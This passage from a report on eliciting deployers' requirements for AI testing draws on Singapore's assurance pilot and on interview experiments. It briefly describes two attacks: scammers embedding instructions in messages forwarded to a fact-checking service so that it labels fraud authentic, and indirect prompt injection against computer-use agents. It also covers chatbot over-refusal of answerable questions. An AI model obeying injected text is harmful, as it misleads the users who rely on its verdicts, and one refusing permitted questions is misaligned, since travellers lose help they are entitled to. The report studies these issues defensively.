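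The translation test also left out much of what it was meant to check. The partners chose translation partly because UltraScale keeps the layout of technical documents, an important selling point. But AIDX submitted 997 sentences from a public translation benchmark one at a time, so the test couldn't show whether a translated manual keeps its diagrams beside the right instructions.

This case also showed that "safety" can mean different things to deployers and AI researchers. In many industries it refers to physical injury and damaged equipment, and AIQURIS found no unacceptable safety risk in UltraScale. AI researchers often use the word for insults and discrimination too, and AIQURIS did find a potential for discrimination, which it listed under ethics. An interviewer who asks such a deployer about "safety risks" could be told truthfully that there are none, and so not learn what the deployer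 needs.

NCS, a technology services company, wanted to check an AI assistant that rewrites Java code, and the choice of risks depended on the tester's tool. The tester, Parasoft, sells a static analysis tool, which examines code without running it. AI Verify Foundation's *Is AI-Refactored Code Safer and Smarter?* (2025) says that the pair focused on security, compliance and coding standards because these were the "most directly assessable" by static analysis. This was practical for an eight-week project, but the risks that are easiest to measure are not necessarily the most severe. For example, a rewritten billing program could pass every such check and still charge customers the wrong amount.

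### Starting from the deployer's worries

Changi Airport Group, which runs Singapore's main airport, took the bottom-up approach with its chatbot, AskMax. Travellers ask AskMax about check-in, transit, shops and transport. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025), the group's main concerns were users' safety, public trust and its own reputation.

Two firms turned these concerns into tests. PRISM Eval, which tries to make AI systems produce harmful content, matched the concerns to six of the 17 categories its tool already covered, such as hate and discrimination, and sent AskMax about 27,000 adversarial prompts. So this exercise, which was meant to start from the deployer's concerns, also ended up using a general-purpose taxonomy, though at a later stage than at Standard Chartered. Guardrails AI stayed closer to the airport's own material. It generated about 100 simulated conversations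 per topic from the documents AskMax uses to answer questions.

The same patterns recurred in those conversations, so the team revised its priorities midway through the pilot. AI Verify Foundation doesn't identify the patterns, but the revision suggests that the planning meetings had overlooked something or misjudged its importance. One of the pilot's more useful results for elicitation is that deployers who have seen their system in conversation may name different risks from those who have only discussed it in a meeting.

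Fourtitude's list was more specific from the start. The company worried that a model trained overseas might not know the laws and customs that help keep the peace between racial and religious groups in South-East Asia. It gave AIDX 68 sample prompts on 34 high-risk topics. Eleven of the topics were racial, ten religious, nine cultural and four about general safety. AIDX applied ten attack methods to each prompt, producing 680 adversarial test cases.

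AI Verify Foundation considers down-selection more reassuring when regulatory compliance is a key concern. It describes the bottom-up approach as often faster and more pragmatic, but warns that deployers may have to justify their choices afterwards. It adds that pairs can combine the two. The case studies don't establish which is faster because they give times only for testing as a whole, which took about three weeks for Fourtitude and about two for UltraScale.

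For elicitation, coverage matters more than speed. The pilot didn't test each approach separately on the same application, so it can't show how much either one misses.

### Needs an outsider would probably have missed

Fourtitude's Malaysian topics are the clearest example of local knowledge. Any evaluator might list religion as a sensitive subject, but it is much harder to know which questions about religion cause offence in Malaysia and which answers break the law there. Although AIDX is based in neighbouring Singapore, AI Verify Foundation's *Assure.ai Customer Service Chatbot* (2025) names extracting this knowledge as a key challenge and Fourtitude's prompts as the solution. Even with those prompts, the partners found a grey zone between acceptable and unacceptable answers.

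Fourtitude also wanted the chatbot to understand Cantonese, Hokkien, Teochew and mixtures of Malay and English. It listed this under friendliness and ease of use, which the pilot didn't test. But a customer who mainly speaks Hokkien might be unable to use the service without it. An interviewer who asked only about safety might never have learned that Fourtitude wanted this.

One concern at Changi Airport was over-refusal, where the chatbot declines a question it has the information to answer. PRISM Eval's scale ran from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, so a chatbot that refused everything would score perfectly but be useless to travelers. Guardrails AI therefore looked for refusals of questions that the chatbot could answer from the airport's documents. AI testers already know about over-refusal, but they need access to those documents to tell which refusals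 are wrong.

CheckMate, the volunteer group, runs a WhatsApp service to which people forward suspicious messages. AI Verify Foundation's *On-demand Scam and Online Fact-checker Using Agentic Workflow* (2025) records that CheckMate worried about subtle attacks by people such as scammers, who might get the service to label a fraudulent message as authentic. Such an attack could easily reach the service, because a scammer can write instructions to the AI into the scam itself, and a cautious recipient who forwards the message to check it will deliver them.

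An experienced evaluator would already have the broad categories of these needs on a list, such as "hate speech", "over-refusal" and "adversarial prompts". The deployers supplied the details that make a test worth running: which topics, which documents, which attacker and by what route. The pilot offers good evidence that deployers can supply details an evaluator would not have foreseen, but little evidence that they can identify wholly new kinds of risk.

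### The successor sandbox and the Starter Kit

The organisers turned the pilot into a continuing programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. It opened on 7 July 2025 and allows up to three months for each round of testing, according to the OECD's database entry, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026). To qualify, an application must teach the organisers something new. IMDA and AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) gives AI agents, data disclosure and industries missing from the pilot as examples. Because the sandbox favours unusual cases, it is a poor guide to how common each need is.

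By May 2026, AI Verify Foundation (2026) counted 30 applications from 14 sectors. That number seems to include the pilot, since its *Case Study Compendium* (2026) lists 17 case studies from 2025 and 13 from 2026. The 2026 cases include a chatbot that gives children early emotional support and another that helps junior doctors look up medication doses. In Thailand, the testing firm Vulcan examined an internal assistant for a company in the Kasikorn banking group. AI Verify Foundation's *Jingjai* lists multilingual and multicultural risks as well as standard ones such as data leakage. Vulcan tested the assistant in Thai, in English, in a mixture of the two, and in Thai typed with Latin letters. An evaluator who had only asked which languages the staff speak would probably have tested just the first two.

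Fourtitude took part again with a different tester, Dynamo AI. According to AI Verify Foundation's *AI Assurance* (2025), Fourtitude's list of sensitivities this time included royalty and politics as well as religion and race. The earlier list had no heading for royalty or politics, although some of its cultural topics may have touched on them. The second project also involved safeguards for several Asia-Pacific countries, so the additions may reflect new markets rather than an earlier oversight. Either way, a list of needs that was adequate for one release may be out of date by the next.

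The pilot also fed into IMDA's Starter Kit. The kit's four common risks, which include hallucination and data disclosure, roughly match the categories of 30 of the 50 risks that testers examined. The other 20 concern reputation, bias, transparency and rules specific to the use case. Some of the matches are generous because they count inaccuracy as hallucination, even when the model has only left something out, such as a polyp from a summary.

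Guidance for everyone has to focus on what applications have in common, so it's unsurprising that it left out more specific needs. The sandbox partly makes up for this with a separate list of considerations for each use, including financial harm, unfair treatment, human oversight and industry regulation. IMDA and AI Verify Foundation also ask participants which parts of the Starter Kit they considered irrelevant, and why. The answers can show what to cut, but to learn what to add, the organisers would have to ask what participants needed and couldn't find in the kit.

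In May 2026 Singapore announced a scheme to accredit AI testers. Accreditation could assure a deployer that a tester runs tests competently, but not that the tester has chosen the right tests.

### Learning from agents in use

From August 2025, Google and three Singapore government bodies spent about four months studying how computer-use agents, AI systems that operate software on a person's behalf, handled realistic tasks. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *AI Agents* (2026) describes three uses, which the participants chose to cover different levels of risk. One agent checked government websites for faults, including inactive pages that the team had planted. Another ran safety tests on chatbots, and a third guided people through applications for social assistance.

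The participants reported four areas of risk: human oversight, security, privacy, and the balance between flexibility and safeguards. The prominent security problem was indirect prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads tricks it into doing something its user never asked for. The balance between flexibility and safeguards mattered especially in testing. An agent that tests other chatbots presumably has to send harmful requests, and safeguards suitable for an agent that helps the public might block those requests.

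Trying out a system this way can reveal practical needs that people wouldn't think of beforehand. For example, the participants suggested that agents may need something better than screenshots when a page is dense with information and accuracy is important. That could matter a great deal on a long benefits form. But the agencies and Google chose the uses, and they would have seen the form as its issuers. An applicant might worry more about whether an agent's mistake could delay a payment.

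### How much the pilot can show

The pilot's participants were volunteers. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* shows that organisations expressed interest in February 2025 and that testing took place in March and April. Like the people in the interview studies, these volunteers probably take testing more seriously than most deployers. The pilot, like Pan and colleagues' study of agents, also left out organisations that had abandoned a project. Some may have done so because the project seemed too dangerous, and their reasons would have been worth hearing. Seventeen deployers are also too few to reveal many rare needs.

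The organisers' own categories may have influenced what deployers said. Synapxe named four priorities for its health chatbot: safety and health, malicious use, fairness, and trust or reputation. All four match areas on the organisers' list of nine, which appears in Standard Chartered's case study. Some of the wording is nearly identical. For instance, both documents explain malicious use in terms of spreading misinformation and encouraging hatred or violence. Synapxe may have shared these concerns, but nobody can tell which priorities it would have named unprompted.

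The testers had commercial interests as well. IMDA and AI Verify Foundation tell testing firms that the sandbox can introduce them to customers and showcase their products, and they warn deployers that a firm may seek paid work after a free test. Guardrails AI later used the airport project to present its simulation product in *Testing Changi Airport's Chatbot* (2025). These interests give the firms a reason to steer deployers towards risks their tools can measure, as may have happened at NCS, and to conclude that customised testing is better than free benchmarks, but they don't mean that the firms invented risks.

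People outside the pairs also can't check whether the deployers worried about the right things, because the organisers sought no access to the test results. If the results were public, one could see whether high-priority risks produced more failures than low-priority ones. The counts show only what deployers said and tested. Some of the counts are also unreliable, so small differences between categories mean little. According to the main report's text, 14 testers used AI models as judges and 13 used human reviewers, but its table has those two numbers reversed. Ten testers used rule-based checks according to the text, but nine according to the table.

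The pilot's most important gap for elicitation is that it did not check for needs that nobody named. At Changi Airport, for example, the group's business staff helped define the imaginary travellers whose conversations Guardrails AI simulated. A real traveller who uses a wheelchair might have pointed out that directions to a gate are useless if they involve stairs. Even if the testers had written their own lists of needs beforehand to compare with the deployers' lists, needs missing from both would have gone unnoticed. A researcher can count those only by knowing the full set of needs in advance, which is possible in an experiment where the researcher writes the interviewee's part.

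## Controlled experiments on how interviews shape requirements

A researcher can measure how much interviewers miss by listing everything a client needs and having someone play the client. Interviewers question this person and report what they learned, and the researcher counts how many of the listed needs appear in each report. In other experiments, users say what they want from a program and the researcher counts their requirements. This simpler design can show that one way of asking yields more requirements than another, but it can't show which needs both missed.

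### Interviews compared with other techniques

In *Effectiveness of Requirements Elicitation Techniques* (2006), Davis, Dieste and colleagues reviewed the experiments they could find and concluded that interviews, preferably structured ones, appear to be among the most effective techniques. In a structured interview, the interviewer prepares the questions, whereas an unstructured one is closer to an open conversation. Several alternatives tended to do worse, including ranking, card sorting (grouping cards that name things from one's work) and thinking aloud (commenting on a task while doing it).

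The review covered 30 experiments, but few addressed the same question because they tested 43 techniques and used 60 measures of success. Many papers also left out the averages or variances needed to combine results into one estimate through meta-analysis. Dieste, Lopez and Ramos, in *Updating a Systematic Review about Selection of Software Requirements Elicitation Techniques*, explain that the reviewers instead used a method similar to counting votes. If comparable studies favoured the same technique, the reviewers became more confident that the effect was real. This method can suggest that interviews do better, but not by how much. Davis and colleagues call the findings preliminary because researchers had generally not replicated the experiments.

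Dieste and colleagues added 13 studies to the earlier review and again found interviews the most effective technique in most situations. In some cases, card sorting was more efficient, as was laddering, in which the interviewer builds a hierarchy of concepts from a person's answers. The earlier review had concluded that laddering and unstructured interviews take about equally long, but this no longer held with the new studies included. Interviews are therefore a sensible default for an evaluator, but the evidence on any particular alternative could easily change.

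*Effect of Requirements Analyst Experience on Elicitation Effectiveness* (Aranda, Dieste and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by Agarwal and Tanniru with 30 students and professionals. Students who used a structured interview did better than both the students and the experienced professionals who used an unstructured one. In *Identifying Moderator Variables Through Requirements Elicitation Experiments Limitations*, Carrizo, Dieste and López cite a 2011 review by Dieste and Juristo that reports a similar overall advantage, but they consider the four available experiments too few for a meta-analysis. Prepared questions help an interviewer cover known topics, but Zowghi and Coulin warn that they can also close off new ideas, so the advantage may not extend to needs the interviewer didn't anticipate.

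### Prompts that help people remember

*An Empirical Investigation of User Requirements Elicitation* (Browne and Rogich, 2001) compared three sets of prompts for getting users to say what a software application should do. One set asked who, what, when, where, how and why. Another came from a theory of how people organise knowledge. The third, which Browne and Rogich built from their own model of elicitation, drew out more requirements than either of the others.

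Hadar, Soffer and Kenzi (2012), in *The role of domain knowledge in requirements elicitation via interviews*, explain that the new prompts didn't depend on the subject, so interviewers could use them without being experts. Prompts written for a particular field are usually more powerful, but writing them takes expertise. Hadar and colleagues also describe techniques from memory research, such as going through events in reverse order or from another person's perspective. An evaluator at Changi General Hospital could ask a clinician to imagine a patient who came back too late, then work backwards through the booking, the summary and the original report. The clinician would have several chances to remember miscounted polyps without the evaluator mentioning them.

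Browne and Rogich measured the quantity of requirements, not their importance. By that measure, a prompt that produces ten requests for different fonts would score higher than one that produces a single requirement about missed cancers.

### Deciding when to stop

Interviewers also have to judge when they have heard enough. *Stopping Behavior of Systems Analysts During Information Requirements Elicitation* (Pitts and Browne, 2004) reports a laboratory study of how 54 practising systems analysts, with an average of 11 years' experience, decided when to stop. Pitts and Browne identified the rule each analyst used, and found that analysts who used certain rules obtained more requirements and a more complete set. According to Hadar and colleagues, the most effective rule was to start with a mental list of issues and stop when every item had an answer.

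Part of this advantage may come from the analysts rather than their lists, since someone who arrives with a good list may be better prepared in general. The scoring may also have helped them. Carrizo and colleagues point out that Pitts and Browne classified requirements with a predefined taxonomy, which would favour an analyst whose mental list happened to resemble it. All the analysts interviewed the same person, so a different rule might have worked better with a different client.

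The obvious mental list for someone evaluating an AI application is a risk taxonomy. If nobody has mentioned a risk on it, such as data disclosure, the interviewer has a good reason to continue and ask about it. Covering every heading is a much weaker reason to stop, because a deployer can answer a question under each one without mentioning the most important need. After finishing the list, the interviewer could return to open questions and continue until several answers in a row add nothing new.

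### When the interviewer gets something wrong

Psychologists have found that people who hear something false about an event tend to recall the false version later instead of what they saw or learned. Appan and Browne (2012) tested whether this "misinformation effect" also occurs when an analyst asks users about their requirements. They found that false information from the analyst made users' stated requirements less accurate, more so in interviews than in surveys.

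Suppose an interviewer says to a hospital clerk, "Since a doctor checks every recommendation before you book the appointment, what happens next?" The clerk may know that some recommendations go unchecked on busy days but still describe the process as the interviewer did, without either of them meaning to mislead the other. The evaluator would then have no reason to test what happens when an unchecked recommendation is wrong.

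Appan and Browne had predicted from social psychology that misinformation would do more damage in person than in a survey. One plausible reason is that people in conversation tend to trust the other person, or at least not to contradict them. A survey can contain the same mistake, but the respondent doesn't have to correct someone face to face.

These findings are compatible with the reviews that favour interviews. An interviewer can ask for an example, rephrase a confusing question or remind someone of a step they skipped, which helps people say more. But each intervention can also introduce a mistake. In an invented example, an interview with a deployer yields 20 requirements, 15 of them accurate, and a survey yields 10, nine of them accurate. The interview yields more real needs, but each survey requirement is more likely to be correct.

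Whether an interview or a survey is better depends on what the evaluator does next. The interview is better for someone who can check each requirement against records or with a second person, because checking can remove the five mistakes but can't recover six needs that the survey missed. Someone who has to write tests directly from the answers has more reason to worry about accuracy. An evaluator can also combine the methods by interviewing people first and then asking them to correct a written version. The written version should ask how the process works as well as whether the interviewer's description is right, since false information also reduced accuracy in surveys.

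### Why a risk list can look complete

A risk list can mislead a deployer by leaving things out, even if everything on it is true. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people a diagram of reasons why a car might not start. It had branches for specific causes, such as the battery and the fuel system, and one for "all other problems". Participants estimated how often each branch would be responsible.

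People who saw the full diagram assigned 7.8 percent of failures to "all other problems". Another group saw a version without the branches for the starting system, the ignition and vandalism. If they had judged the causes in the same way and noticed everything that was missing, they would have assigned 46.8 percent to "all other problems", but they assigned only 14 percent. Experienced mechanics also allowed too little for missing branches.

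Some participants may have counted a missing cause under a neighbouring branch, for instance by treating a faulty starter as a battery problem. A deployer given a risk list could similarly describe an omitted need under the nearest heading, which would at least keep it in the record. The participants were also estimating frequencies, not naming their own needs. Even so, the experiment gives an evaluator good reason to doubt a "no" in answer to "Is anything missing?" A deployer who has just read the Starter Kit's four common risks may say no sincerely and still overlook a need. Synapxe, whose priorities in the Singapore pilot all matched the organisers' list, may have overlooked other concerns in the same way.

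### Open questions first, prompts second

An interviewer can use a risk list without letting it shape everything the deployer says, by showing it late:

1. Ask the person to describe their work with the system, what has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong, and what they do to prevent it. Record the answers before suggesting any risks.
2. Use prompts that help them remember without naming a risk, such as working backwards from a bad outcome.
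3. Show the risk list and ask for a concrete example under each heading that applies. Mark the needs that come up only at this stage.
4. Write up the requirements and ask the person to correct them, using records where possible.

The marks in the third step let the evaluator see what the list added. A need that someone mentions only after seeing the list may still be real, since prompts can remind people of things they forgot. A concrete example makes it easier to tell a remembered problem from polite agreement. If the deployer can't say who encountered the problem or when, the evaluator can still record it as a possibility to investigate.

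Open questions take time, so if they come first, a busy manager may leave before the interviewer reaches the list. Some people also find it hard to answer "What could go wrong?" without an example. The interviewer can give one from an unrelated product, which explains the question without suggesting an answer.

None of these experiments directly compared asking open questions before showing the list with asking them afterwards. The case for asking them first is a small inference from the combined results. If an interviewer's statements can distort what people recall, an account recorded before those statements is safer. Showing the list afterwards keeps most of its benefit, because it can still remind people of needs they had forgotten. The list doesn't help with needs that people leave unsaid because they seem too obvious, so those call for other methods.

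### Interviewers who know the subject

*Effect of Domain Knowledge on Elicitation Effectiveness*, by Aranda, Dieste and Juristo, tested whether knowing the subject helps an interviewer, as an evaluator might hope when reading about colonoscopy before interviewing endoscopists. Fourteen master's students in Madrid spent up to 30 minutes interviewing a researcher, who played a client, about a messaging application. Three days later they did the same for a machine that recycles batteries, which was unfamiliar to almost all of them. The researchers had listed 54 requirements, concepts and processes for the application and 51 for the machine, and they counted how many appeared in each student's report.

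Three months later, after a course in requirements engineering, 12 of the students did two more interviews and another did one. The familiar subject was now university enrolment, and the supposedly unfamiliar one was share trading. The table gives the average percentage of listed items that the students reported.

| | Familiar subject | Unfamiliar subject |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course, client A | 28 | 25 |
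| Before the course, client B | 48 | 51 |
| After the course, client A | 46 | 40 |
| After the course, client B | 85 | 62 |

In a joint analysis of all the interviews, interviewers who knew the subject found 7.3 percentage points more than those who didn't (95 percent confidence interval 2.6 to 12). Students found 20.9 points more after the course than before it. Those who interviewed client B found 26.7 points more than those who interviewed client A, over three times the difference associated with knowing the subject.

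The two largest effects are hard to interpret. Client B spoke Spanish with native speakers, while Client A spoke English, a second language for him and nearly all the students he met, so language may explain much of the gap between the two clients. The second pair of subjects may have been easier, which would exaggerate the benefit of the course. Ten of the 13 students said they were familiar with share trading, so the experiment may have underestimated the value of knowing the subject.

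Still, the results suggest inexpensive ways to improve an evaluator's interviews. The evaluator could talk to more than one person at each deployer, since a single unforthcoming interviewee could hide half of what the organisation knows. The evaluator could also interview people in the language they use at work. Practice may help too, because students found about seven points more in the second interview of each pair than in the first, although that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

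### What knowledge adds and what it hides

Hadar and colleagues studied the questions interviewers ask. Final-year students in Haifa interviewed classmates who played clients, and later, in teams, interviewed real customers. Some interviewers knew the subject well and others didn't. The researchers classed a question as specific if it concerned details of the subject, such as "What happens when a reader does not return a book on time?" A general question, such as how many people will use the system, could apply to almost any software.

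With real customers, teams that knew the subject asked an average of 4.7 specific questions, compared with 1.0 for the others. In the classroom, the averages were 2.6 and 1.7. The two groups asked similar numbers of general questions. However, in one of the two rounds of classroom interviews, all the knowledgeable students asked about university registration and all the others about biomedical experiments, so the difference in topic may have contributed to the result. Hadar and colleagues also counted questions rather than correct requirements, so the results don't show whether the specific questions were the right ones to ask.

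At the hospital, an interviewer who understands endoscopy could ask what the tool should do when the laboratory receives fewer polyps than the doctor removed. An outsider might not realise that the two numbers can differ. But an interviewer who knows the subject may skip questions whose answers seem obvious, or hear the answer they expected. In the students' comments, Hadar and colleagues found 222 statements about the benefits of knowing the subject and only 17 about the drawbacks. Fifteen of those 17 came from students who knew the subject, which suggests that people who don't know it don't see the drawbacks.

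Hadar and colleagues then interviewed five analysts with 8 to 16 years' experience. All agreed that knowledge can lock an analyst into one point of view. One admitted to sometimes interrupting customers and later discovering that they had meant something else. Analysts from consultancy firms added that copying the previous project is the quickest way to earn a fee. AI testing firms could face the same temptation. A firm that has tested ten hospital chatbots will find it cheaper to reuse its list for the eleventh than to ask how the eleventh differs.

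### Years of experience

Experience differs from knowledge of a subject, since someone can have conducted hundreds of interviews and know nothing about batteries. Aranda and colleagues studied experience by combining 12 sets of interviews from 2007 to 2015. Most participants were master's students, but 21 came from a requirements engineering conference. The interviews were about either the battery machine or the messaging application. The table shows how the percentage of items found changed with each additional year of experience.

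| Experience | Unfamiliar subject (69 results) | Familiar subject (29 results) |
|---|---|---|
| Interviewing | +0.5 | +4.4 |
| Requirements work | +0.3 | +2.9 |
| Software development | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| Professional work in general | −0.5 | −2.6 |

For the battery machine, the four kinds of experience together explained only 2 percent of the variation between interviewers. For the messaging application, interviewing experience seemed to help and general professional experience seemed to hurt, but neither effect was statistically significant (p was about 0.08 for both). Only one participant in the messaging interviews reported five or more years of interviewing, so the estimate of 4.4 points a year is weak evidence about veteran interviewers. The two columns also aren't fully independent, because they seem to include the same 14 students who took part in the study of domain knowledge.

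Aranda and colleagues conclude that analysts should move only between projects in the same or related fields. Their 29 results are weak support for this advice, which also doesn't account for the fixed point of view that Hadar's analysts described. The finding for unfamiliar subjects has stronger support because it agrees with other research. Davis and colleagues found that experience didn't seem to matter, and among the 54 analysts in Pitts and Browne's laboratory, the correlation between years of experience and number of requirements was only 0.075. An evaluator choosing an interviewer for an unfamiliar industry therefore shouldn't give much weight to years of experience.

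### Adding an outsider to the team

If domain knowledge helps people but also makes them overlook things, a team might benefit from including someone without it. Niknafs and Berry, in *The impact of domain knowledge on the effectiveness of requirements engineering activities*, tested this with 40 teams of three, mostly students of computing or other technical subjects. Each team spent half an hour thinking of requirements for a word processor that handles both right-to-left and left-to-right text. Niknafs and Berry chose this subject because people who write Persian, Hebrew or Arabic know its difficulties well, while most other people have never encountered them.

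Every participant first attended a short lecture on the subject. The researchers judged the ideas without knowing which team had produced them. They counted an idea as feasible if it was relevant, correct, well presented and possible to implement.

| Outsiders in the team | Median number of ideas | Median number of feasible ideas | Average number of computer science students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1.75 | 1.0 |
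| 1 | 16 | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 17 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 31.5 | 4.5 | 3.0 |

The medians rise with the number of outsiders, but so does the number of computer science students, so the table can't separate their effects. Statistical tests of the mix alone found no significant effect on any measure, but with only ten teams of each kind, they could easily have missed a real effect. Teams made up entirely of outsiders had the highest medians, which doesn't fit the idea that a mixture works best. Niknafs and Berry nevertheless conclude that an outsider with a computing background improves a team, though they call the results inconclusive.

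These teams were also brainstorming without a client. An outsider may produce more ideas because nothing rules them out, but an interviewer has to understand someone else's answers. Aranda and colleagues suggest that this difference is one reason knowledge helped in their interviews but seemed to hinder in some brainstorming experiments. For an AI evaluation, a brainstormed idea is a hypothesis about what could go wrong, and someone still has to ask the deployer whether it could.

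The outsider and the specialist could reasonably interview together, with the outsider opening and the specialist asking follow-up questions. The outsider can ask an endoscopist what a summary is for without seeming incompetent, and the specialist will notice when the answer leaves out the laboratory report. No experiment here tested such a pair, and two people from the same firm may share more assumptions than they realise.

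### Scripted clients and real deployers

Carrizo and colleagues examined five interview experiments, all done in laboratories. The experiments' limitations included a single session, a single subject, role-playing and problems that weren't complex. These restrictions make it possible to count what an interviewer missed, but they also remove much of what makes it hard to interview people at a bank or a hospital.

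In the study of domain knowledge, for example, the clients had memorised a complete description of the system. They answered every question as fully as they could but volunteered nothing. No hospital employee has a complete description, and some have reasons to hold back, such as fear of a legal claim. Others will volunteer a story that answers a question the interviewer didn't ask. Real interviews could therefore uncover less or more than the experiments suggest.

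The scoring is a bigger problem for anyone interested in safety. Aranda and colleagues excluded non-functional requirements, which describe how well a system must work rather than what it must do. These include reliability, security and many safety requirements. When students asked about them, the clients said they weren't relevant. A student who asked how reliably the battery machine must contain poisonous metals would have earned no credit. The later study of experience also excluded these requirements. Interviewers who did well in either study were good at finding out what a system does, but they may or may not be good at finding out how it could hurt someone.

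The interview topics were also deliberately simple, involving few people and no business rules. Knowing the topic may add much more than seven points in a field with several volumes of rules. But using students as interviewers may matter less here than usual, because many AI evaluators have never conducted a requirements interview and may resemble a master's student more than an analyst with 11 years' experience. This makes the apparent benefit of a 40-hour course one of the more promising results for them.

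Researchers could test the effect of question order on real deployers by randomly assigning them to see a risk list either at the start or after open questions. Each person could take part only once, because they couldn't forget the list afterwards. Aranda and colleagues calculated that a comparison between separate groups needs 102 participants to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect, but the Singapore pilot had only 17 deployers. Researchers could recruit enough people by interviewing several employees at each organisation, as long as everyone there got the same order. Because colleagues tend to think alike, this design would probably need more than 102 people. Using a language model to conduct the interviews would make that affordable but would introduce other biases. The researchers could then compare the two sets of answers with the incidents each deployer recorded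 over the following year.

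## Why experts leave requirements unsaid, and how to bring them out

Unlike the scripted clients in the interview experiments, experienced staff work largely from habit, and many have never had to explain their habits to an outsider. An evaluator can therefore ask good questions in a sensible order and still miss the most important need.

### Reasons for silence

In 2002 Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, distinguished things we know, things we know we don't know, and things we don't know we don't know. Sawyer, Gervasi and Nuseibeh (2011), in *Unknown Knowns*, pointed out that he had missed a fourth kind, things one person knows but doesn't pass on. They say this can happen because the person sees an advantage in silence, doesn't realise the information is useful, tries to explain it and fails, or is unaware of knowing it.

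Gervasi and other researchers later developed a framework for judging whether a person who holds information can access it, can express it and has said it. The table combines the first two questions with what the interviewer knows, using invented examples from the hospital.

| Does the expert know it? | Can the expert say it? | What the interviewer knows | Usual name | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
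| Yes | Yes | Has heard and understood it | Known known | Recommendations must follow the task force's guidelines |
| Yes | Yes | Suspects that it exists | Known unknown | The unit must have some rule for examinations that stop halfway |
| Yes | Yes | Doesn't suspect it | Unknown known | On busy days, clerks book from the summary alone |
| Only in practice | No | Doesn't suspect it | Unknown known | A senior nurse can tell that a summary looks wrong but can't say how |
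| No | No | Doesn't suspect it | Unknown unknown | Next year's laboratory reports will have a layout that nobody has tried on the tool |

The clerks and the nurse share a label but need different treatment, so the reason for their silence matters more to an evaluator than the label. A clerk will probably describe the busy days if asked, but the nurse would have to show which summaries look wrong. Researchers also draw the boundaries between labels differently, and some would put the nurse's skill in the last row because she doesn't know what she is relying on.

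Such a skill may not be beyond words. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote that we can know more than we can tell, but Zappavigna (2007) argues that people do express this knowledge, through grammatical patterns they don't notice. Zappavigna's thesis pilots an interview method in which the interviewer follows up on those patterns. For example, a nurse who says "the summary gets checked" has left out who checks it and against what, so the interviewer can ask. The pilot doesn't show that the method finds more than ordinary follow-up questions do.

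Sometimes experts leave a requirement unsaid because they have never formed one. *Known and unknown requirements in healthcare* (Sutcliffe, Sawyer and colleagues, 2018) describes a project to detect early dementia from changes in how people use their computers. The researchers planned to ask clinical experts which changes to look for, but the experts agreed only in part, and workshops and a questionnaire produced only a partial model. Similarly, a hospital may never have decided how many wrong summaries in a thousand it could tolerate. An interviewer who presses for a number will probably get one, but it won't be a requirement anybody held before the interview.

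### Topics that people raise unasked

If people leave out some topics more than others, interviewers can prepare questions on those. Burnay, Jureta and Faulkner (2014), in *What Stakeholders Will or Won't Say*, interviewed requirements engineers to draw up a list of topics. They then surveyed business people about which topics they would mention spontaneously, and asked students similar questions about social networking websites. The resulting map shows how likely each topic is to come up unasked. Burnay and Snoeck (2017), in *Trust in Requirements Elicitation*, list the six most likely and the six least likely of the 30 topics.

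| Most likely to come up unasked | Least likely to come up unasked |
|---|---|
| Why the organisation needs the new system | The users' rank in the organisation |
| The company's financial and IT strategy | Relationships between users |
| Who will use the system | Best practices in the business |
| The company's departments and teams | Laws and standards that apply |
| Where people need access to the system | How the company measures the system's success |
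| The company's history | Specific facts about the customer |

An evaluator can look up the relevant laws, but rank and relationships among staff are harder to discover from outside, and they can affect whether a mistake gets corrected. A junior doctor who notices a wrong polyp count may say nothing if a senior colleague has already approved the summary. Where that happens, the hospital can't rely on a second reader, and the evaluator should set a stricter standard for the tool.

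The survey recorded what people thought they would mention, which may differ from what they do mention. Aranda, Dieste and Juristo (2024), in *Visibility of Domain Elements in the Elicitation Process*, call its results inconclusive but note that more experienced users tended to volunteer more. The 12 topics come from ordinary software projects, and none is about what could go wrong. They are a useful reminder when preparing an interview about safety, but the interviewer has to add questions about harm.

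### Interviews that stay near the centre

Interviewers miss things too. Aranda, Dieste and Juristo went back to the interviews about the messaging application and the battery machine, and counted how many interviewers had reported each item. Unlike an interviewer's total score, these counts show how much the interviewers' findings overlap. Two interviewers who each find 40 percent of the items have found 80 percent between them if their items are all different, but only 40 percent if they are the same.

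The interviewers found many of the same items. For the battery machine, most interviewers reported 47 percent of the concepts and processes, and most missed another 44 percent. The commonly reported items clustered around the obvious ones, such as the battery, the machine and the step of separating batteries. More experienced interviewers found much the same items as beginners. Aranda and colleagues suggest that interviewers start with the central ideas and move to neighbouring ones, but rarely jump to distant ones.

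Sending more interviewers is therefore inefficient. If only one interviewer in ten finds a given item, five independent interviewers will all miss it about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). It is better to start some interviews away from the centre. At the hospital, an interviewer could begin with the booking desk or the laboratory and work towards the summary.

Part of the loss happened after the interview. The researchers had 24 other students listen to a recording, less than seven minutes long, that described one of the two systems in full. The students had 20 minutes to listen and could replay any part. They then wrote a report and answered a questionnaire. The table gives the average percentage of items found.

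| | Interview, then report | Recording, then report | Recording, then questionnaire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging application | 35 | 35 | 71 |
| Battery machine | 42 | 56 | 67 |

Students who had heard everything about the messaging application wrote down about a third of it, but could recall twice as much when a questionnaire prompted them. The questionnaire may have helped some of them guess, and the groups were small. But the earlier experiments on knowledge and experience also scored written reports, so interviewers may have heard some of the items they seemed to miss and left them out. An evaluator can reduce such omissions with little effort by recording the interview, if the deployer agrees, and having a colleague question the interviewer afterwards from a checklist.

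### Misunderstandings and naive questions

For *Ambiguity and Tacit Knowledge in Requirements Elicitation Interviews*, Ferrari, Spoletini and Gnesi held 34 simulated interviews with 18 people who had ideas for new software. Eleven were experts in fields such as medicine and art history, and seven were software engineers. Ferrari conducted every interview and noted each remark that seemed ambiguous, 232 in all. The researchers distinguish four kinds of ambiguity:

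- The interviewer can't make sense of a remark. An art historian mentioned the "connoisseurship method", which Ferrari had never heard of.
- The interviewer sees two plausible meanings. Someone designing a website for proposing laws spoke of "specific areas", which could have meant places or policy topics.
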